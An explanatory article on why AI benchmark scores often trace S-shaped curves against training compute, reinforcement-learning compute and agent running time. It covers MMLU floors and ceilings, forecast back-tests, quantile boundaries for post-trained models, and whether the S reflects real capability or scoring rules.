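# S-shaped benchmark curves: how AI test scores rise with training compute and time

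## Benchmark scores, training compute and the S-shaped curve

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a model's benchmark score is the percentage of those tasks it gets right. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. When they plot the scores of many models against the computation used to train each one, or against release dates, the points often form an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid. Scores stay near the bottom for a long stretch, climb steeply, then level off near the top. Forecasters extend these curves to estimate what larger models will do. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, also assumes a sigmoid in the scale it uses to rank models by capability.

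### Floor and ceiling

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks. It has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. A model that guesses at random will get about 25% right. This is the benchmark's floor, and a model can know a fair amount and still score close to it.

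Hendrycks and colleagues ran MMLU on four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Model size is measured in parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, which showed no gain from size, but the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. On easier tests of commonsense and language understanding, the smaller versions scored well above chance and improved more steadily with size, so the flat stretch on MMLU came as much from the difficulty of the questions as from the models.

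The floor depends on the test's format. It drops to 20% with five options, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports for a commonsense test, and is close to zero when a model has to produce its own answer to a hard problem. Scores from guessing also vary more around the floor on a short test. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items with four options each, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Pure guessing on this test will score between about 19% and 31% in nineteen runs out of twenty, so a score of 29% is weak evidence of any knowledge.

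At the top of the curve, faulty questions keep the maximum attainable score below 100%. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the whole benchmark contain errors. Some questions were unclear or missing part of their text. Others had no correct option, several correct options, or the wrong answer in the key. A model that always gave the true answer would lose most of these marks, which puts the ceiling at around 94%. This figure is approximate because a model may still gain marks on faulty questions by luck or by having memorised the key. In two subjects, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues considered a possible sign of memorisation. Errors are also concentrated in certain subjects. In virology,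 57% of the checked questions had errors, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the checked virology questions but 91% on the sound ones.

Grading can also be faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes automatic graders that mark a right answer wrong because its format differs from the key. Together, flawed questions and faulty grading can greatly lower recent models' scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 47% before the audit and 79% after the auditors removed flawed questions and corrected the evaluation. If the model earned nothing on the faulty items and 79% on the rest, the ceiling of the original test was about 60%. By this rough estimate, the score of 47% may have been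 most of the way to the ceiling, even though it looks like the middle of the curve.

### Training compute and the logarithmic axis

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule of thumb: 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. The examples are tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, when the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, requires about four more, bringing the total to six.

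*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives a training compute of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used the same compute budget but had four times as many parameters and was trained on far less text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Compute alone therefore does not determine a score, and the scores of models with different designs will scatter around any curve drawn through them.

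The compute figures on the horizontal axis also contain errors. Where developers publish too little to count operations, Epoch AI estimates compute from the type and number of chips and the training time. It gives each figure a confidence grade of within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31. For some models, it fits sigmoid curves to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curves to find the compute that would match an observed score. Epoch AI warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how scores depend on compute, because they would lie on the curve by construction.

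Plots of scores against compute nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width, because the compute values range too widely for an ordinary axis. Models from 2010 in Epoch AI's records used between 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP, while the largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On an ordinary axis wide enough for Grok 4, every model with less than a hundredth of its compute would fall in the leftmost 1% of the plot. Compute has also grown roughly exponentially. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which on a logarithmic axis is a steady 0.7 tenfold steps a year.

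### Loss

Benchmarks are one way to measure how models improve with more compute. Developers also track a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one tenth, and zero if the model was certain of the right token.

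Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%, and the next tenfold increase removes another 11% of what remains. Such a law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan and colleagues expected the line to flatten eventually, since text is not perfectly predictable, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that limit into their own formula:

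$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such a law is a local empirical description whose slopes differ between experimental settings.

Loss falls by the same few per cent at each step, without the flat start and steep middle of an S-shaped curve. However, it is hard to tell what a given loss means for any practical task, so researchers turn to benchmark scores, where the S-shape appears.

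### The logistic function and the logit

The commonest sigmoid is the logistic function, 1/(1+e^-x), which runs from 0 to 1. To fit benchmark scores, researchers stretch it between a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{score} = \text{floor} + \frac{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}{1 + e^{-(a+bx)}}$$

When the horizontal axis shows compute, x is the logarithm of compute. Of the formula's four parameters, the floor and ceiling set the levels at which the curve flattens, b sets how quickly the score climbs between them, and a shifts the whole curve left or right. The midpoint, halfway between floor and ceiling, is at x = -a/b, where a + bx equals zero. The curve is steepest there, rising by b × (ceiling - floor)/4 per unit of x.

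Suppose a benchmark has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, with b = 2 per tenfold increase in compute and a midpoint at 10^23 FLOP (so a = -46). These numbers are invented to resemble a four-option test with some bad questions.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the way from floor to ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2% | 26% |
| 10^22 | 12% | 33% |
| 10^23 | 50% | 59% |
| 10^24 | 88% | 85% |
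| 10^25 | 98% | 92% |

A tenfold increase in compute adds 7 points at the bottom of the curve, 26 on each side of the midpoint, and 7 at the top.

This S shape depends on the logarithmic compute axis. If the climb from 10% to 90% of the curve's range takes more than an 81-fold increase in compute, the same function on an ordinary axis has no slow start. It rises fastest at the beginning and then gradually flattens. The climb in the invented example takes about a 157-fold increase, so its S would disappear on an ordinary axis. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) remarks that one might naturally expect a sigmoid from any measure with limits at both ends, and that the logarithm is what needs explaining.

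The formula has four parameters, and data from half a curve determine only some of them. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) fits a curve of this form to MMLU scores, with loss in place of compute. It sets the maximum at 80%, which no model in its data exceeded, but the error count of Gema and colleagues implies a much higher ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a related sigmoid to a later stage of training, in which models learn from rewards. It leaves out data from the earliest, low-compute part of that stage because the fits are more stable without them.

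The logit transformation turns a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1 into the straight line a + bx. For a score s written as a fraction, the logit is ln(s/(1-s)), so 10% becomes -2.2, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 2.2. Equal distances on the logit scale can cover very different numbers of percentage points. For example, the step from 50% to 90% is as long as the one from 90% to 98.8%. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit.

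If a benchmark's floor is above zero or its ceiling is below 100%, the logit formula uses the score's height above the floor as a share of the distance from floor to ceiling. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU, which gives a logit of -0.2 without this adjustment and -1.1 with the floor set at 25%. The GPT-3 version that scored 24.9% is just below the floor, so its adjusted score has no logit.

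### An observed curve and a link function

The term "S-curve" is used for two different claims about benchmark scores. The descriptive claim is that scores look S-shaped when plotted against training compute or date. Anyone with the data can check this, though the measurements are imperfect. For example, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a summary of a study by David Owen, calls the relation between overall performance and scale "consistent with an S-curve".

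The other claim is a modelling choice. Many statistical models represent an AI system's underlying capability as an unobserved quantity to be estimated from its scores. These models use a link function, a rule that converts each level of capability into an expected score. The rule could be a sigmoid, for example, or a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a sigmoid to model benchmark scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the work behind Epoch AI's capability scale. They chose it because, they write, scores show "a roughly sigmoidal relationship with compute scaling and with time".

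A plot of benchmark scores against training compute combines two relations, one between compute and capability and one between capability and score, but doesn't show capability itself. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an S-shaped plot implies a sigmoid link between capability and score. But if capability rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, a linear link would produce the same plot. Capability has no natural unit, so we can rescale it to fit either account, and we can't tell them apart from the plot alone.

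The case for the link therefore depends on why the S-shape occurs and how reliable it is. Researchers interpret the evidence in three ways. Some treat the S as a regularity of AI training, stable enough that a curve fitted to smaller models can forecast the scores of larger ones. Others think that the models improve smoothly, as their loss does, and that the scoring rules produce the S. A third group thinks no single shape describes benchmark scores, because some tasks follow a sigmoid and others clearly do not, and a smooth average over many tasks can hide the difference.

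## The case that scores follow an S-curve in training compute

If test scores reliably follow an S-curve as training compute grows, a curve fitted to small models should predict the scores of larger models left out of the fit. Forecasters call this kind of check a back-test. The evidence for the S-curve comes mainly from back-tests and from comparisons of how well a sigmoid and other curves fit the same data.

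### Back-tests on BIG-Bench and MMLU

David Owen ran an early set of back-tests for Epoch AI in 2023 and published them as a paper in 2024. He gathered MMLU and BIG-Bench scores for 36 models of different sizes, from 11 architectures, whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. BIG-Bench is a large collection of varied language tasks, with a harder subset called BIG-Bench Hard.

Raw compute is a poor horizontal axis for such a mixed group, because models such as Gopher and Chinchilla can score differently with the same training compute. Owen therefore used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and number of training tokens. He then converted that loss to "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach it when size and data are in the best proportion. On this axis, Gopher would lie to the left of Chinchilla. The method misses differences in the quality of the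 training text because it estimates loss from model size and token count alone instead of measuring it.

For each back-test, Owen hid the models with the most scaled compute, fitted a sigmoid to the rest, and compared the extended curve with the hidden scores. Across a tenfold increase in scaled compute, the mean error for the benchmarks as a whole was 6 percentage points, and it grew gradually over larger increases. Whether a 6-point error is small depends on where the models are on the curve. In the invented example of the previous section, a tenfold increase adds 26 points near the midpoint, so a forecast that is 6 points off still captures most of the gain. Near the ceiling, the same increase adds only 7 points, so assuming no change would be almost as accurate. The forecasts also needed some models that had already begun to improve, because a steep climb is hard to predict from scores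 near the floor.

Results for single BIG-Bench tasks varied much more. The curves predicted over half of the tasks with an error below 10%, but some had far larger errors, particularly those scored by multiple choice, and a few clearly departed from a sigmoid. The single-task forecasts still beat chance and a simple baseline that used each task's average score. This is good evidence that scores depend on scale, but weaker evidence for an S-shape, because many other rising curves would also beat a flat average. With only tens of data points per task, Owen used simple curves with few parameters and could hardly have distinguished between similar shapes.

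Owen also extended his curve past the largest models of the time. It reached 80% on BIG-Bench, which he took as human-level performance, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute. He put the chance of reaching 80% by 5 × 10^26 FLOP at about 90%. The second compute figure is about eight times the first, or about sixteen months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Developers have since trained models at this scale, including Grok 4, but properly checking the forecast would require their scores on the same BIG-Bench tasks, with the same prompts, and an estimate of their scaled compute.

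The nearest later figure comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they estimate that the best openly released models can reach 70% on BIG-Bench Hard with 10^24 FLOP, a sixtieth of the compute in Owen's forecast. This is consistent with his forecast of 80% at 6 × 10^25 FLOP and may mean the forecast was too cautious. It confirms neither, because the 70% is for top models after extra training, while Owen's curve ran through the middle of his data.

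### The upper boundary of post-trained models

That extra training is called post-training. Developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. Anyone can do this with an openly released model, and the results differ widely. Zhang and colleagues' data include 167 models from before July 2024 and another 197 from early 2025 that were all built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. These models have the same pre-training compute, so they form a vertical column when scores are plotted against it.

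A curve through the middle of such columns would mix good post-training with bad. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what score a developer can expect from a given amount of compute with current methods, so they looked near the top of each column. They avoided the highest score because one odd model can set it. For example, one model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model on the same base scored 36%. Leaked questions or training aimed at the test could produce such a gap. The highest score also tends to rise just because more people have tried.

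They therefore estimated the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models with a given compute do not exceed, and called it the capability boundary. Their method, quantile regression, differs from ordinary curve fitting in how it penalises errors. If r is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty is

$$\rho(r) = \max(0.98\,r,\ -0.02\,r)$$

A model 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the total penalty, and a model 10 points below it adds 0.2. Because of this imbalance, the total is smallest when about 2% of models lie above the curve. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the sharp corner at zero in the penalty's graph so that a computer could minimise the total more easily.

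The curve itself was the four-parameter sigmoid of the previous section, with the logarithm of pre-training compute as x. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested thousands of open models in the same way, and from about 2,400 further models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted boundaries were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
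|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a mathematics collection | 54% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To see whether such boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, then three successive quarters ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that the two periods shared. The tests therefore don't show whether a curve would hold at higher compute.

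The sigmoid was compared with three alternatives. The simplest was a constant, the same score at every level of compute. A binned estimator divided the compute range into intervals and gave each its own constant, producing a series of steps. The most flexible was a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can take almost any shape as long as it never falls. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks and three tests. The penalty is what the fit minimises, and the coverage error is the gap, in percentage points, between 98% and the share of models below the curve.

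| Curve | Penalty, same period (× 10^-3) | Penalty, next period (× 10^-3) | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Binned | 4.01 | 5.00 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Monotone spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement over the constant comes from using compute at all. In the next period, the staircase reduced the penalty by about 95% as much as the sigmoid did, though it assumes only that the curve has steps. The spline is a stronger test of the S shape because it could follow a boundary with two separate climbs or a kink, which the sigmoid could not. Yet its penalty in the next period was almost the same as the sigmoid's, and its coverage was slightly worse. This is the best evidence in the study that a simple S is adequate.

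However, the comparison did not include a straight line cut off at the floor and ceiling. Because a spline can also form a straight line, its tie with the sigmoid does not show how much the boundary curves. Where the data cover only the steep middle of an S, all three shapes nearly coincide.

On four benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the coverage error stayed within 2 points from each period to the next. This limit is less strict than it sounds because the target is 98%. The share of new models below the curve can be at most 2 points too high, and if it is 2 points too low, twice as many new models as intended score above it. Still, the curves did not drift much over these nine months, while developers released several new families of base models.

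On MATH Level 5, by contrast, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than expected, most clearly in the earliest test. The same happened to a lesser degree on IFEval. The 2,400 additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, extend the comparison by a year. The leaderboard boundaries generally stayed above the best of these models. The exceptions were mainly on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose at the high-compute end and hardly moved at the low end. A boundary set too high would also pass this check, so the check is better at detecting progress than at confirming the curve.

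Zhang and colleagues could still fit a sigmoid to the mathematics scores in each period, but its parameters changed between periods. A second statistical model in the study, which uses model size and date instead of compute, gives a rough idea of how large such changes can be. For language models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of both increases may reflect more compute, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text.

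Zhang and colleagues also compared the upper boundary of post-trained models' scores with the scores of official base models. A base model trained with more compute quite often scored lower than one trained with less, while the boundary seldom fell as compute rose. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where post-training adds the most. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the model's score before post-training.

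This finding supports the S-curve view, since it suggests that some of the scatter in earlier plots came from comparing models at different stages of preparation. But statistics alone would explain some of the difference. A base model contributes a single score, which is affected by quirks of its training data and answer format, while a high percentile summarises dozens of attempts to improve on that model. The percentile would therefore be steadier even if compute affected both in the same way.

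Two other results suggest that the scores share a component driven mainly by compute. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the six benchmarks to a few statistical components, the first three accounted for about 95% of the variation between models, and only the first rose clearly with compute. They also recovered nearly the same boundaries from a well-chosen sample using about 20% of the evaluation resources, and on GPQA and MuSR using 5%. The four parameters are easy to estimate if the sample covers the whole range of compute.

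The S-curve was harder to see in other data. On an older version of the leaderboard, every benchmark had levelled off by the third period, and only MMLU still showed a clear relation between compute and the attainable score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. Among frontier models, including closed ones, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, and a sigmoid and a spline gave similar curves. Scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, did not rise with compute, possibly because pre-training compute excludes the compute used for reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve mathematical reasoning.

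### Reinforcement-learning compute

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems and receives a reward for each correct answer, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Developers have quickly increased the compute they spend on it. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, OpenAI used over ten times as much for its o3 model as for o1, its predecessor. The study, led by researchers at Meta, asks whether the early part of a training run can predict the rest, and fits this curve:

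$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R is the pass rate, the share of attempts that give a correct answer, and C is the compute spent so far. The pass rate rises from R₀ toward a ceiling A. The term (C_mid/C)^B equals e^(-B(ln C - ln C_mid)), so the curve is again a logistic function of the logarithm of compute, with its midpoint at C_mid.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They measured compute in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). In their longest run, they fitted an S-curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The later scores lay close to the extended curve. They found the same with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, when they fitted the curve to the first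 16,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 45,000.

The alternative to the sigmoid here was a power law, A - D/C^B, the kind researchers use for loss. The two are nearly the same in the upper part of the curve, where C is much larger than C_mid. There the fraction 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B) is approximately 1 - (C_mid/C)^B, so the sigmoid is approximately A minus a constant divided by C^B. They differ at lower compute. As compute decreases, the sigmoid levels off towards a floor, while the power law keeps falling and eventually drops below zero.

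The power law and the sigmoid gave different forecasts. When the researchers fitted both to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% and the sigmoid predicted 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's prediction dropped to 74% and the sigmoid's stayed the same. The power law predicted the right ceiling only when they fitted it to just the late part of the run, by which time a forecast is of little use.

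This is strong evidence against the power law, although the sigmoid's ceiling was restricted to between 45% and 80% during fitting, which ruled out an error as large as the power law's. But the fitted ceiling was well inside those limits and close to the true value.

The lower half of the S has less support. The fits exclude about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises rapidly and almost linearly. They also apply only to training methods that remain stable. The researchers' own baseline method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which no smooth curve would have predicted.

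The ceiling in these runs depends on the training method, unlike the ceiling that faulty questions put on a benchmark. With one earlier method, computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, while three repeats of the final method differed by at most 1.5 points. An extended curve therefore predicts where a given method will level off, but a better method can move the whole curve, much as newer models did on MATH Level 5.

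Most reinforcement-learning runs may be too short to show whether scores follow an S-curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the same sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data on average. The plateau that would distinguish them usually appears only late in training, beyond the compute most research groups can afford. Forecasts worked well up to twice the compute used for fitting in mathematics, but less well in coding and planning.

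### Running time on long tasks

A third kind of compute is what a finished model uses while it works. An agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, may spend hours trying and improving solutions to one task. Its parameters do not change during this time, so an S-curve in running time would show that the shape recurs when compute produces progress without training, but not that training follows one.

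*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, contains 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific research, formal proofs and games. Five models worked on each task in three separate runs of 12 hours. The study records the best score an agent has reached so far, on a scale of 0 to 100 for each task, and averages these scores over all tasks. It then fits a sigmoid in the logarithm of time, with a floor of zero:

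$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

The curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation for every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a best-so-far score can never fall and an average over 134 tasks is very smooth. Comparing the sigmoid with other curves is more informative. Its typical error was 0.390 points, against 0.717 for a straight line in the logarithm of time. The line did worse because it gives every doubling of time the same gain, whereas the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, rose by 6.7 points between two and four hours and by 4.1 between four and eight.

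*EdgeBench* also tried three other S-shaped curves, whose errors were between 0.398 and 0.404 points. The data therefore favour a curve that flattens, but they barely distinguish the logistic from the other S-curves. The straight line was also at a disadvantage because it had two adjustable parameters, while the S-curves had three. In a separate forecast, sigmoids fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below 1 point for each model. This forecast covers less than a doubling of time, and the models had made most of their gains by 6.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

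An agent's best score can rise without cumulative progress, because repeated independent attempts can also raise it through luck. To check this, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, using the same 12 hours in two ways. One continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of six fresh two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. Luck could explain much of the score, but the agent gained another 6.9 points by building on its own work.

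In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the logistic curve and the straight line on more equal terms. They used 71 tasks in ten categories, drawn from *EdgeBench* and a similar benchmark called AutoLab, with four or five models in each category. Both curves started from A + B × log time, with A and B estimated from the models' scores on 29 other benchmarks. The straight line used this value as the predicted score, while the logistic curve passed it through the logistic function. They fitted both to early scores, up to eight hours on the EdgeBench tasks and 60% of the allotted time on AutoLab, and tested them on later ones.

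The logistic version had an average error of 2.50 points, compared with 2.83 for the straight line. The logistic version was better in eight of the ten categories, but often by tiny margins. In games, the errors were 1.07 and 1.09. Nearly half of the total advantage came from one AutoLab category, puzzles and challenges, where the logistic version cut the error from 5.86 points to 4.28 on only five tasks. Assuming that the last early score would not change gave an average error of 3.10 points, so about half of the logistic version's modest improvement over that baseline came from the choice of curve.

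*EdgeBench* also proposes a reason why progress should follow a logistic curve. It treats each task as a network of small achievements, each worth part of the score, in which completed parts make neighbouring parts easier to complete. An agent that has a working program, for instance, can test changes to it. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. If x is the completed share of the attainable score, the model becomes

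$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta\,x\,(1-x)$$

The solution is a logistic function of the logarithm of time. On this account, the S-shape arises from the way work builds on earlier work, and it would appear even with a perfect scoring rule.

But the equation depends on strong assumptions. Completed parts must help unfinished ones about equally across the network, and the network must grow so that each further step in difficulty takes a constant multiple of the time. The network is also theoretical, and nobody has observed it. The main evidence for it is therefore the curve's good fit, which other mechanisms could also produce.

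Single tasks usually don't look like the average. Some have long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. In one run, an agent had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The sigmoid fits better as the researchers average over more tasks. According to their derivation, the average forms a single logistic curve only if the tasks have similar midpoints and slopes. They expect the law to fail where midpoints are widely scattered or one bottleneck holds up the rest of a task.

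## The case that the S-shape comes from how scores are measured

Loss falls steadily as training compute grows, but benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve. On the measurement view, the S appears only when steady improvement is expressed as a percentage score, so its shape depends mostly on the test's questions and how they are marked. If this view is right, forecasters should look for a regular trend in loss or another measure of capability.

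### From question difficulty to an S-curve

Suppose each question has a difficulty and each model a capability, both on the same scale, and a model answers a question correctly whenever its capability is at least as high as the difficulty. For a model of capability θ, the score is the share of questions with difficulties up to θ:

$$\text{score}(\theta) = F(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of questions with difficulty} \le \theta}{\text{number of questions}}$$

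F is the cumulative distribution function of the questions' difficulties. When a model improves slightly, it gains the questions whose difficulty lies between its old and new capability. The score therefore rises faster when the test has more questions in that range.

A ten-question test shows how much the shape of the score curve depends on the mix of question difficulties. The table gives the scores of six models, with capabilities from 1 to 6, on four versions of the test. In the bell-shaped version, the difficulties are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In the equal version, all ten questions have difficulty 4. The clustered version has five questions of difficulty 2 and five of difficulty 6, and the even version has two at each level from 2 to 6.

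| Capability | Bell-shaped | Equal | Two clusters | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The six models are the same in every column and improve at a steady rate, but the shape of the curve depends on the mix of difficulties. The bell-shaped mix produces an S, with gains of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 points. Equal difficulties produce a single step, two clusters produce a staircase, and an even spread produces a straight line cut off at the floor and ceiling. If each tenfold increase in training compute raises capability by one unit, the columns also show how score changes with compute.

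The strict rule is unrealistic, since a real model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Item response theory, the branch of test statistics that infers ability and question difficulty from answers, replaces the rule with a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here d is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success depends on capability. The expected score is the average of these curves over all the questions. Ten questions of equal difficulty now give a logistic curve instead of a step, and if a is small enough, the two clusters produce a single smooth rise. So several mixes of questions can produce an S-shaped score curve, and the shape does not prove that the difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution.

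Researchers have begun to measure the mix of difficulties directly. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates each question's difficulty from up to 32 attempts per model, then plots the cumulative distribution, which is F in the formula above. It uses item response theory because a simple failure rate depends on how capable the tested models are. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), the questions in some benchmarks are nearly equal in difficulty, while in others they range smoothly from easy to hard. Ho and colleagues fitted their capability scale to average scores because many benchmarks lack published results for individual questions, so the scale cannot show these differences.

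A single scale of difficulty is also only an approximation. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) orders models from weakest to strongest and finds where in that order the answers to each question change from wrong to right, and how abruptly. Some questions show local reversals, where a stronger model fails and a weaker one succeeds.

A bigger problem is that capability has no natural unit, so stretching parts of its scale can turn the S into a straight line without changing any of the model's answers. Explaining an S in training compute therefore requires a measure of capability that comes from outside the test and rises steadily with compute, and the reduction in loss is the obvious candidate.

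### All-or-nothing marking

Scoring rules can bend the curve even when every question is equally hard. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and the grader gives credit only if all 20 are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, receives credit with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
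| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |

As accuracy per token rises from 90% to 99%, the all-or-nothing score, which gives credit only when every token is correct, rises from 12% to 82%. A grader who counted wrong tokens instead would see their number start to fall well before the all-or-nothing score rose noticeably above zero.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, connected this effect to the power law for loss. If ℓ is a model's loss on each token of the answer, its chance of getting one token right is e^-ℓ, by the definition of loss. Its chance of getting all K tokens right is then e^-Kℓ. They let the loss fall as a power law in the number of parameters. With training compute C in place of parameters, the score becomes

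$$\text{score} = e^{-K\,(C_0/C)^{\alpha}}$$

where C₀ and α are constants. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-curve, though a lopsided one that is steepest at a score of 37% instead of halfway up. The loss that went into it was a plain power law.

In the same formula, a longer answer moves the curve to the right, but only α affects its steepness. For the score to climb from 10% to 90%, the loss on the answer must fall by a factor of 22. That would take about 10^27 times as much compute with the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for general text, but about 480 times as much with an exponent of 0.5. All-or-nothing marking therefore produces a steep climb only when loss on the answer falls much faster than loss on ordinary text. This is plausible for arithmetic, where only one next digit is correct, but the marking rule does not explain why it happens.

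### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about scoring rules grew out of a dispute over sudden jumps in scores. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extending the smaller models' scores would not predict it. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until it reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP for the same jump. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM rose above chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

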